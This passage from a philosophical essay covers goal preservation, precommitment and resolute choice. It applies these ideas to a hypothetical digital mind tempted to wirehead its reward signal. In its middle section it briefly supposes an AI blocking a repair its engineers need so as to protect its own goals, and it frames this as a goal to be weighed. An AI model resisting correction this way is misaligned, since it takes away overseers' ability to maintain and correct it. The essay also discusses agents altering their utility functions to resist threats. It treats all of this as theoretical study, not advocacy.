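Even a V_0 agent sometimes does better by changing its goals, for instance to save memory, to win other people's trust or to satisfy a preference about its own goals. Bostrom adds that it might also change its goals to please or frustrate people who have preferences about what it wants.

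Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, focus on strategic reasons for an agent to alter its utility function. Doing so might help it bargain better, make believable promises or resist blackmail, but only if others can see at least part of the function.

Suppose the digital mind expects to produce 100 units of research. A blackmailer is sure to threaten to delete data worth 80 units unless the mind hands over computing time worth 30. The mind would rather pay and keep 70 than refuse and keep 20, and the blackmailer can see this in its utility function. Now suppose the mind first changes the function so that paying counts as the worst possible outcome. A blackmailer who notices has nothing to gain from a threat. If there is still a probability p that the threat comes and the mind loses its data, it can expect

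100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p

units of research. That is more than 70 whenever p is below 3/8, so by its original values the mind should make the change if it puts the risk lower than that.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use examples of this sort to argue against a strong reading of Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On that reading, the claim holds in every environment. But an agent surrounded by competitors might have to adopt whatever utility function is best for bargaining, which would rule out some combinations there. This is compatible with the weak reading, on which each combination is possible in some environment.

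Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it keeps its goal because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström then imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps the machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If refusing would lead to fewer paperclips than obeying, the machine should switch goals for the same reason.

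Decision theories differ on whether the machine should give in to the threat. In causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter, and once the kidnapper has made the threat, obeying has the better effects. Under functional decision theory, an agent asks which way of deciding would work out best overall, and a machine known for never yielding might not have been worth kidnapping. Häggström considers the choice between such theories a deep philosophical issue that rarely matters in practice today but may prove crucial for understanding how a superintelligence would reason.

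### How likely an agent is to keep its desires

These exceptions don't show how often changing a goal would benefit an agent. Gallow addresses this in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires. He gives each way the world might turn out a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.

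We can easily invent cases in which Sia should not keep her desires. Suppose she has two buttons in front of her and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. She could keep her present desire by never pressing the left button, but then she would never do what she wants. If she presses it, she loses the desire, but she then presses the right button, gets the desire back and can press the left one again.

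In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. A bias appears once Sia has further choices to make. In Gallow's simplest case, she first decides whether to keep her desires and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes her desires, she will certainly choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. If she prefers a now, changing her desires makes no difference to her. If she prefers b, she will want to keep them. Either way, she has no reason to change them.

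Sia may also care about whether her desires change. There are then three outcomes: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If she keeps her desires, she can choose either a or b, so she will change them only if she likes the third outcome more than both of the others. Gallow shows that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If the values she places on the three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, and the probability is 2/3. With nine prizes instead of two, and a change that still leads to one known prize, it would be 9/10.

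Gallow does not assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so concludes only that keeping desires is more likely than changing them in a great many cases. Still, Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue. For the sake of argument, Gallow assumes that Sia's desires are random, though training an AI for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task.

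Gallow also warns against assuming too quickly that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Most people could achieve more of their goals if they were billionaires, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes several recent definitions on which instrumental convergence means only that certain subgoals are useful for many final goals. The digital mind could agree that keeping its interest in biology would be useful and still think that a particular lock is not worth its drawbacks.

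An agent may also have several final goals, and what helps one may hinder the others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, but it applies to goal preservation too. If the digital mind also cared about its engineers' safety and could protect its interest in biology only by blocking a repair they needed to make, it would have to weigh one goal against the other.

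### Promoting a goal compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that claims about what almost any agent has reason to do need an account of what it is to promote a goal. A natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it above some baseline, but the obvious baselines lead to wrong answers.

One baseline is the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it only by doing nothing more. Doing nothing is then Artie's only way to promote the goal, but it can't raise the probability of success above that baseline.

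Another baseline is the probability just before the agent acts. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. There is an 88 per cent chance that Artie will publish regularly, a 10 per cent chance of publishing sporadically and a 2 per cent chance of not publishing at all. The chances of tenure are 95 per cent with regular publication, 75 per cent with sporadic publication and 0.1 per cent with none. Before Artie decides, the overall probability of tenure is

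0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

Publishing sporadically would lower this to 0.75, so by this baseline it works against getting tenure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin prefers to compare one action with another. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal G if

pr(G | the agent does φ) > pr(G | the agent does ψ)

Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with not publishing at all, but not compared with publishing regularly. Sharadin's main target, the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal, is incomplete without a stated alternative.

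The claim that an agent promotes its goals by preserving them is incomplete in the same way. Pressing the button promotes Marian's goal compared with leaving it alone. But suppose she could also hire a reliable painter to finish the wall on the second day. Pressing the button might make a blue wall no more likely than hiring the painter would. In that case, pressing would no longer be a necessary means, and the delay objection would not apply if Marian hired the painter and let her own interest lapse.

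Whether a lock on the control promotes the digital mind's goal depends on the alternative. The natural comparison is with leaving the control open and taking no precautions. If the mind has a 0.7 chance of solving its problem with the lock and a 0.4 chance without any protection, the lock clearly promotes its goal compared with doing nothing. But if a firm decision never to touch the control would also give it a 0.7 chance, asking for the lock instead would not promote its goal, and any drawback of the lock would count against it. If the decision would give it only a 0.5 chance, the mind would have a reason to ask for the lock, provided the lock's drawbacks were not too great.

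## When an agent with fixed goals gains from being bound

An agent binds itself by making it impossible to depart from its plan later, or by attaching a heavy penalty to doing so. The value of binding is easiest to judge for an agent whose goals never change. In most decision problems, such an agent carries out its best plan without help, so it gains nothing from binding itself. Philosophers disagree about whether the exceptions count against the agent, the usual theory of rational choice, or neither.

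### Why the best plan stays best

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the plan it judges best at each later step. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, sets out the standard result that an agent has this property if it maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by conditionalisation and keeps the same preferences.

The proof is short. Suppose the best plan, P, has a probability p > 0 of bringing the agent to a certain later point. At the start, P is worth

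p × (value of the rest of P from that point) + (1 − p) × (value of P if the agent never gets there)

Suppose the agent gets there and finds a way to continue that is worth d more than the rest of P. It could have planned to continue that way from the start. That would have added p × d to the plan's value and changed nothing else, so the new plan would have been better than P. But P was the best plan, so there is no such continuation.

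The proof needs a fixed utility function, because otherwise the agent would measure d differently at the two times. It needs conditionalisation so that the agent's later probabilities match the ones it used when planning for that point. The claim "changed nothing else" is true only if nobody treats the agent differently because of what it would do later. A best plan must also exist, which is certain if the agent has finitely many choices with finitely many options each.

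An example adapted from Siniscalchi illustrates the result. An urn holds 40 amber balls, 20 blue and 30 green, and someone draws one. The agent can take a safe prize worth 1/2 if the ball isn't green. Or it can wait to hear whether the ball is green and, if it isn't, bet on amber or blue for a prize of 1. Waiting and betting on amber is worth 40/90, or about 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the safe prize and 0.22 for waiting and betting on blue. If the agent hears that the ball isn't green, the chance of amber rises to 2/3 and the chance of blue to 1/3, so amber is still the better bet.

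The result can fail for an agent that does not maximise expected utility. Suppose the agent knows only that 30 of the 90 balls are amber, and it judges every plan by the worst mixture the urn might contain. Suppose also that a green ball now pays 1 whichever plan it chooses. Planning to bet on blue is then worth 2/3, since 60 balls are blue or green. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, it will bet on amber, because the urn might contain no blue balls. Planning to bet on amber is worth only 1/3. An agent that foresees the switch will therefore take the safe prize, worth 1/2, although binding itself to bet on blue would have been worth 2/3.

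An agent that meets all the conditions has no such use for binding. Binding could at most hold it to its best plan, and it will carry out that plan, or one just as good, without being bound.

### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that the ability to bind oneself can save a perfectly rational agent from a sure loss, even if the agent's values stay the same. They grant that binding was already known to help someone like Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to distort his values.

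In the main example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds numbers to the example. Satan first offers half the apple, then a quarter thirty seconds later, an eighth fifteen seconds after that, and so on, so he makes all the offers within a minute. Eve gains utility equal to each piece's fraction of the apple. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden and she loses 10 units of utility, but there is no penalty for taking only finitely many.

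Eve believes that what she does with one piece has no effect on what she does with the others. She considers the first piece. If she is going to take finitely many of the rest, she will stay in the garden either way, and the piece adds 1/2. If she is going to take infinitely many of the rest, God will expel her either way, and the piece still adds 1/2. So she takes it. By the same reasoning the second piece adds 1/4, the third adds 1/8, and piece number n adds 1/2ⁿ. She takes them all and ends up with

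(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) − 10 = −9

She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and about 0.999 if she had stopped after ten.

Eve could avoid this if the number of pieces were finite. If Satan cut the apple into a million pieces and God expelled her only for taking all of them, she would refuse the last one. With infinitely many pieces there is no last one, and no single piece determines whether she is expelled. The proof of dynamic consistency does not help either, because Eve has no best plan. Whatever finite number she settles on, one more would be better. The value of her plans climbs towards 1 as she adds pieces, but the plan of taking every piece is worth −9. Barker, Bartha and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this discontinuity at infinity.

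If Eve can bind herself at the start, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no others. Merely planning to stop there doesn't help, because after a million pieces the next one still adds a little. The binding has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with observing that even a tiny, independent chance of failure at each piece, such as one in ten million, would make it certain that Eve takes infinitely many.

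Infinity can cause trouble even when there are only two choices. In another of their puzzles, two tickets, A and B, are each worth some power of two in dollars, and their average value is infinite. You learn that A is worth $4. B is then worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, so you pay one cent to receive the difference, B − A. Someone then erases your memory of A's value and tells you that B is worth, say, $8. The same reasoning now favours A, so you pay another cent to receive A − B. The two differences cancel, and you have lost two cents. An agent that could bind itself would commit beforehand to refusing both deals.

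### Rewards for what an agent would do

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a case that involves no infinities. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

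Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. Intending to drink and then drinking is then worth $990,000 more to you than never intending to drink. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking will leave you the equivalent of $10,000 worse off either way. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, so you expect not to, and you can't sincerely intend to do what you expect not to do. It seems you will miss out on the million, although you would gladly be ill for a day to get it.

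You could solve the problem by giving yourself a reason to drink. Kavka suggests, for example, arranging that if you don't drink, everything you own goes to your least favourite political party or a hitman kills you. That would make the intention possible and leave you $990,000 better off, before the cost of the arrangement. The billionaire's contract rules out all such arrangements. Kavka concludes that we can't adopt intentions at will, just as we can't adopt beliefs at will, because intentions depend on reasons for the act as beliefs depend on evidence.

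The proof of dynamic consistency fails here because changing the end of the plan also changes an earlier payoff. Planning to skip the drink saves $10,000 in the afternoon but loses $1 million in the morning.

Newcomb's problem has a similar structure, with a predictor in place of the scanner. You may take a closed box alone or with a second box that holds $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. According to causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't affect what is already there. According to evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence of what she predicted, you should take only the closed box. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself before the prediction will commit to taking only the closed box, but she gains nothing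 by binding herself afterward.

Being able to bind itself can even leave an agent worse off. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a variant in which one box is empty and the other, which is closed, holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent can take only the closed box, take both, or let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether she predicted correctly. On one version of causal decision theory, an agent that makes the two choices separately will take only the closed box, bet that she was right, and collect $125. An agent that must choose a whole plan can't settle on that one, because if it expected the closed box to be full, it would expect $175 from taking both boxes and betting against her. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against her, which is worth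 $75 on average.

### A threat that has to be believed

Outside philosophers' examples, the ones who respond to what an agent would do are usually other people. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a view that became influential in the 1950s, that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be irrational but threatening one could be entirely rational.

Suppose country A values peace at 100. If country B attacks, A gets 20 if it holds back and 0 if it retaliates. B would gain from an attack only if A held back. Once B has attacked, A does better to hold back, and B can work this out in advance. So A's threat to retaliate has no effect, B attacks, and A gets 20. Now suppose A builds a machine that retaliates automatically and shows it to B. B keeps the peace, A gets 100, and the machine never fires. If there is still a probability q that B attacks, A can expect

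100 × (1 − q) + 0 × q

which is more than 20 as long as q is below 0.8. But the machine helps only if B believes in it. If A built it in secret, B would attack as before and A would get 0. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, adds that a threat needs a promise to go with it. If B thought that the machine would fire whatever it did, it would have no reason to keep the peace.

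The same difficulty affects offers of help. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the favour. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone. Gauthier argues that a rational farmer can count returning the help as part of the best course of action available, and so can sincerely offer to do it. According to Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory also made it rational to carry out threats, but his 1994 theory covered only assurances. Assurances differ from threats in that a farmer who returns the help is still better off than one who harvests alone, whereas if A retaliates it ends up with 0, less than it would have had without the machine.

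### A bad situation or a bad rule

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve does nothing irrational. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom cares only about Eve and advises her on one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every adviser gives good advice, but God still expels Eve. In their words, rational people who can't bind themselves may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

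Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. If a theory of choice gives a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Meacham distinguishes binding that gives an agent an extra option, such as a rope, from binding that gives it the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Meacham argues that the defence must rely on extra options. Willpower doesn't help an agent that still follows standard decision theory at every step, because the agent can't carry out a plan that the theory rules out.

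The Binding Principle also affects other disputes. Evidential decision theorists tend to leave Newcomb's problem richer than causal ones, and they use this as an argument against causal decision theory. One reply is a case in which the evidential theorist does worse. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it. The evidential theorist always backs the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if the prediction is a win and loses less if it is a loss, and can expect to lose $7 over the series. The causal theorist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

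If the Binding Principle is right, this reply fails, because an evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions. Newcomb's problem still counts against the causal theorist, since the predictor might have acted before the agent was born, leaving her no chance to bind herself. The principle was meant to protect standard decision theory, but it would give evidential theorists an advantage over causal ones.

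Meacham rejects the principle. Someone who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a theory for leading agents to disaster in the original one. Omniscience would help too, but nobody excuses a theory just because it gives bad results only for agents who aren't omniscient. Meacham accepts that a theory is blameless if no theory could avoid the disaster without binding, but some theories can. Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent does what its initial beliefs and utilities would have led it to bind itself to do. Eve could then stop after a million pieces without being bound.

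This alternative ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them and ignores the chance that the agent won't, which is a serious weakness. Meacham admits that, on this view, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she expects to start drinking. By the same reasoning, the digital mind should leave its control open even if it expects to give in, because the best strategy is to leave the control open and never touch it.

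Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defends Eve in a different way. He calls a sequence of actions tragic if, at every point, the agent would prefer some other possible sequence. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between a person's earlier and later selves. Each self does what is best given what the other does, but both would prefer the result of neither doing so. We don't usually call two prisoners who both confess jointly irrational, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't call the two selves that either.

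Hedden's argument starts from the idea that a hiker who doubts she can wade across a swollen creek isn't irrational to turn back, even if she could in fact cross. He infers that an agent's options are only the decisions she can make at the time, so rationality applies to those decisions and not to whole sequences of actions. Whether Eve makes a mistake then depends on what she believes about her decisions. She should decide to stop after a million pieces if she thinks that decision would hold, but if she thinks no such decision would hold, she makes no mistake by taking each piece. She may also have decided rationally each time if she decides to stop, wrongly expects to keep to it, and later changes her mind.

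*Rational choice*, however, applies a standard of rationality to sequences. It proposes that a person's choices are rational only if any sequence they permit ends in an outcome the person would have chosen directly. Eve fails this test because she would never choose expulsion. Money-pump arguments raise the same issue because they also depend on evaluating a whole sequence of choices. Barker, Bartha and Hájek point out that Eve can be money-pumped too, although nothing seems wrong with her preferences, and conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid if no solution to her problem works. Hedden would still call intransitive preferences irrational, but because there can't be more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A.

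On Hedden's view, Eve can be fully rational and still need to be bound, whereas according to cohesive decision theory she only needs to follow a better rule.

### Which cases bear on wireheading

If the digital mind's interest in biology were certain to stay fixed, it would not need a lock to restrain its own choices. Leaving the control alone would seem as good to it in ten years as it does today, so the mind would leave the control alone. This fits the earlier theorem about realistic agents.

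Satan's apple is less relevant to wireheading than it seems. Eve wants every piece of the apple, whereas the mind's goal gives it no reason to turn up the signal for even one afternoon. One such afternoon might look as harmless as one piece of apple, and a long run of them would end the research, but the number of afternoons is finite, so an agent that adds up their effects can find a point at which to stop. Dreier's observation about reliability applies better. An ideally rational mind never slips, but a hardware fault could open the control by accident. If the chance of this is one in ten million on each of ten million occasions, the probability that it happens at least once is about 63 per cent.

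The toxin puzzle does not apply directly, because it requires an agent to intend something it will later have reason not to do. An agent with fixed goals can sincerely intend to leave the control alone, since it will still want to when the time comes.

The threat and the harvest are more relevant because other people may need convincing. The engineers can't see the mind's goals directly, so they may refuse to give it a larger laboratory while it can reach the control. If the laboratory would add 30 units of research and the lock would subtract 5, the mind should ask for the lock, even if it would never have touched the control. As with A's machine, the lock has to be visible, because a secret one would lose 5 units without persuading anyone.

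None of these cases includes the danger that led the agent to consider binding itself, which is that the reward signal might change its utility function. The proof of dynamic consistency compares plans by a single utility function, so it no longer applies if that function changes.

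## Resolute choice as an alternative to precommitment

An agent whose preferences will change may not want to follow later the best plan it can make today. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who makes the best plan for spending a fixed stock of savings over many years. He concluded that people generally won't follow such a plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

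The cause is the way people discount the future. An agent with a constant discount factor never changes the relative weight it gives to two dates. If 1958 counts for nine-tenths as much as 1957 when the agent looks ahead from 1956, it still does once 1957 arrives. Strotz showed that only this kind of discounting guarantees that a person will still endorse the original plan at every later date. He suspected that most people are born with a different kind, which gives extra weight to the near future.

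Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, borrows an example from the psychologist George Ainslie. Someone may prefer a cheque for $100 now to one for $200 in three years, but prefer $200 in nine years to $100 in six. One formula that gives this result divides the value of a reward by 1 + Di, where i is the delay and D is the discount rate. If D is 1 and the delay is in years, $100 now beats $200 in three years by 100 to 50. Six years before the smaller cheque is due, the larger one wins by 20 to about 14. The preference reverses when the smaller cheque is two years away, although neither cheque has changed.

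Strotz described two remedies. One is precommitment, or binding oneself in advance. Strotz, for example, chose to receive a nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, giving up some interest. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Strotz did not count sticking to the old plan as a remedy, on the grounds that it isn't rational to obey a plan just because it used to be the best one.

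### One choice, three ways to make it

The digital mind can face a simple version of the same problem. Today it either asks for the lock or leaves the control open. If it leaves the control open, next year it will either abstain (leave the signal alone) or lapse (turn the signal up). By then its preferences will have shifted. The table gives the value of each outcome to the mind as it is today (the earlier self) and as it will be next year (the later self).

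| Outcome | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self | Who ends up there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control open, mind abstains | 10 | 5 | Resolute chooser |
| Control locked | 8 | 4 | Sophisticated chooser |
| Control open, mind lapses | 3 | 6 | Naive chooser |

A naive chooser sees that abstaining is worth 10, so it plans to abstain and leaves the control open. The next year it values lapsing at 6 and abstaining at 5, so it lapses, which is worth only 3 by the values it had when it made the plan.

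A sophisticated chooser starts with next year's choice and works backwards. It predicts that it will lapse if it can, so leaving the control open would actually yield 3. The lock yields 8, so the chooser asks for it.

A resolute chooser also plans to abstain and leaves the control open. Next year it would prefer to lapse, but it abstains because that was the plan, and it ends up with 10. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, a resolute agent fits its later choices to its plan, while a sophisticated agent does the reverse.

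The naive chooser does worst by the values of the self that made the plan but best by the values of the later self. Anyone defending resolute choice therefore has to explain why the earlier values should still count after the agent's values have changed.

Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* lists three requirements for good planning that McClennen proposed, and each kind of chooser here breaks one of them. An acceptable plan should remain acceptable as the agent carries it out. The agent should aim for the same outcome whether it chooses in one step or in several. And at each point, it should choose as it would if it were facing the remaining options for the first time, a requirement known as separability. The naive chooser breaks the first because it drops its plan. The sophisticated chooser breaks the second because it would choose to abstain if it could settle everything today. The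 resolute chooser breaks separability because it would lapse if it faced next year's choice without any history.

### Why a lock is second best

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) argues that precommitment is second best because it uses up resources. Suppose a person pays someone to carry out irrevocable instructions that match what the person already planned to do. Both the earlier and the later self are poorer by the fee, which the person could have saved by simply following the plan. Precommitment also limits freedom and makes it harder to respond to surprises. Ulysses could have done little about a mutiny while he was tied to the mast.

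In the table, the lock leaves the earlier self worse off by 2 and the later self worse off by 1, compared with abstaining. McClennen grants that these losses are no objection to the lock if the agent can't avoid them. But the agent needs the lock only because of its habit of deciding afresh at each step, so it has a reason to change that habit.

McClennen doesn't want resolve to let an earlier self tyrannise over later ones, so his argument requires that both selves do better under resolve than under the lock. In this example they do, since the earlier self gets 10 rather than 8 and the later self gets 5 rather than 4. If the later self valued abstaining at only 3, it would be better off locked, and McClennen's case for resolve would not apply.

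The condition does not by itself rule out lapsing, because no outcome is better than a lapse for both selves. But the earlier self would not give up the lock, worth 8, for a lapse worth 3. Abstaining is the only alternative to the lock that both selves would accept. Lotito points out that in more complicated cases, two outcomes may each be better for every self than the outcome of sophisticated choice. The condition doesn't determine which of the two to choose, and Lotito suggests treating that choice as a matter of bargaining.

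McClennen also argues from consistency. Decision theorists advise against choosing naively because sophisticated choosers do better. By the same standard, they should recommend being resolute, because resolute choosers do better still. McClennen concludes that advice about precommitment is for agents who are not fully rational. If so, the digital mind would need the lock only to make up for a defect in its rationality.

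This conclusion has limits. A resolute agent keeps to its plan only if events unfold as it expected, and an agent that doubts its ability to choose rationally has less reason to rely on resolve. McClennen's argument also applies only if the song changes what Ulysses prefers. If the song overwhelms his will, as a physically addictive drug might, McClennen accepts that it is reasonable for Ulysses to have himself tied up as a precaution.

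### Why the later self should comply

By the time the later self chooses, it can no longer end up locked, so the 4 it would have got from the lock is no longer a possible outcome. It can choose either 6 or 5, and it is unclear why it should choose 5.

One reason a later self might keep to an earlier plan is gratitude. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper discusses Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. Her earlier self values sticking to the diet at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and giving up at 1, while her later self values them at 3, 1 and 5. If Irene leaves her jaw free, her later self can see that she was spared the option she values least, and gratitude and relief may help her keep to the diet.

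This may well work for some people, but it does so by changing the values of the options. If relief adds more than 2 to the value of sticking to the diet, Irene now prefers to stick to it and no longer needs resolve; if it adds less, she still prefers to give up. The digital mind would need relief worth more than 1. Defenders of resolve need a reason for the later self to comply even though it prefers not to.

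Gauthier looks for that reason in how an agent deliberates. On this view, an action is rational if it follows from the deliberative procedure that serves the agent best, even if another action would serve it better at the time. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, explains how Gauthier's procedure for assurances would apply to resolutions. The agent compares how well it would have done if it had never made the resolution with how well it will do if it acts on the resolution now. Without a resolution, the digital mind would have chosen the lock, which its later self values at 4. Abstaining is worth 5, so it should abstain.

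The procedure doesn't bind an agent to every plan it makes. In MacIntosh's summary of Gauthier's principles, a rational agent abandons an intention if it expects that carrying it out would leave it worse off than never having formed it. The later self could therefore drop a plan that is worse for it than the lock.

Thoma objects that Gauthier's procedure works for the two farmers only because their preferences stay fixed. The retiring farmer still has the preferences he started with, and he can see that a procedure requiring him to return help satisfies them better than one that doesn't. A tempted agent's preferences change, so the agent has no fixed standard for comparing procedures. Gauthier's procedure is best only by the earlier self's values. By the later self's values, the best procedure is one that leaves the control open and then allows a lapse, which is worth 6.

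Gauthier later pointed out that people facing a temptation often still want to resist similar temptations at other times. Thoma gives the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a television programme in a coffee break. After the first episode, she wants to watch a second, even though she wants to stop after one tomorrow. But the rule she would like best at that moment is to watch one episode every day except today, and it is not instrumentally irrational for her to make that exception.

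Thoma also rejects McClennen's picture of cooperation between selves. If the earlier and later selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the deal. It is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without asking and now expects help in return. If they are the same person, that person has changed her mind, and the case is like that of a farmer who no longer wants his neighbour's help, which leaves the neighbour no reason to insist on giving it. Thoma doubts that the selves can be close enough for the later one to accept the resolution as its own, as McClennen needs, but not so close that its new preference replaces the old one.

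McClennen replies to this kind of objection by attacking separability. If past plans can never count, a fully rational agent will do worse than one with the right sort of irrationality, which McClennen finds too paradoxical to accept. Verbeek discusses a counterargument from the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that we have to discover which rule of choice is correct and can't just pick the one with the best results. Velleman's reason is that picking a rule is itself a choice, so it assumes we already know how to choose rationally. Verbeek then argues that naive, sophisticated and resolute choice can each be acceptable in some circumstances.

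Even if good results give the digital mind an excellent reason today to become resolute, it will still need a reason to abstain next year, when it will already have had the benefit of an open control.

### Regret and closed questions

The philosopher Michael Bratman takes a position between the resolute and sophisticated ones. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, reports that Bratman finds resolution too rigid because it stops people from responding when their ranking of options changes. Sophistication, by contrast, can't explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan they no longer rank first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Bratman holds that a planner should consider how things will look at the end of the plan and, other things being equal, avoid changes that it will regret.

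Bratman's condition fits the television example well. The viewer wants to stop after one episode, wants a second one for a while, and then wishes she had stopped. If the digital mind's shift in preferences is temporary, it too will regret its lapse, because it will rate the lapse at 3 once its old values return. If the shift is permanent, it will never regret the lapse, and the condition gives it no reason to abstain.

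In more recent work, Bratman has moved away from the idea that rationality requires people to act against their present preferences. According to the encyclopedia, he suggests that a good plan may instead put people under rational pressure to change those preferences.

Richard Holton's defence, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), starts with the earlier question of whether to reconsider at all. Holton treats a resolution as an intention that someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later, and argues that it can be reasonable not to reconsider when those desires arrive. A dieter who walks past a bakery without reconsidering her diet doesn't act against a fresh judgement that she should buy a cake, because she hasn't made one. This largely avoids the problem of acting against one's present judgement, but it offers little to someone who has already reconsidered and now thinks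 a lapse would be best.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman defends habits of not reconsidering plans partly on the grounds that agents like us have limited resources and can't rethink everything. That reason would not apply to an ideally rational mind with ample computing time. Such a mind could still have a reason not to reopen a question if it expected its judgement to be worse when it did so, but it would then be guarding against a defect in its own reasoning.

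Some philosophers doubt that resisting temptation depends on resolutions. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose argument the encyclopedia describes, imagine someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second never matters, but enough seconds will ruin the memo. Rationality requires her to stop in time, but not at a point she had planned. This helps an agent who still has the larger goal and is at risk from many small delays, but not the later self in the table, which has one choice and prefers the lapse overall.

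### Judging the plan from the start

Greene accepts that plans can guide later choices but thinks that McClennen relies too heavily on resolutions that an agent has actually made. Someone who doesn't foresee a problem won't make a resolution about it, so resolutions can't help them. Under Greene's rule, called inceptive maximisation, an agent should do whatever belongs to the plan that would have had the highest expected utility at the beginning, whether or not the agent ever resolved to follow it.

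The rule is mainly useful in cases involving prediction. In an example from Derek Parfit, a driver stranded in the desert will get a lift only if the rescuer predicts that he will pay $1,000 afterwards. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing. But before the prediction, a plan to pay would have made rescue more likely, so under Greene's rule he should pay. The beginning has to come before any relevant prediction, and Greene suggests it may even have to come before the agent existed.

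In these cases the agent's basic desires stay the same, and under Greene's rule the agent judges plans by its present utility function. The rule therefore doesn't simply require the later self to obey the earlier self's values. It can still favour abstaining, because the earlier self acts like the rescuer. The earlier self leaves the control open if it predicts that the later self will abstain, and asks for the lock if it predicts a lapse.

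Suppose the earlier self predicts correctly with probability q, whichever choice the later self is going to make. By the later self's values, the two plans are then worth:

Abstain: 5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q

Lapse: 4q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 2q

Abstaining is better if q is more than 2/3. A later self that follows Greene's rule should therefore abstain if the earlier self was a fairly good predictor, even though lapsing would now bring it 6. This gives the later self a reason based on its own values, the kind of reason that critics say McClennen and Gauthier fail to provide. But the later self has to accept that it should still follow the plan that was best at the start, even when it knows the prediction has already been made, and anyone who accepts separability will deny this.

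### Whether the preference is the right standard

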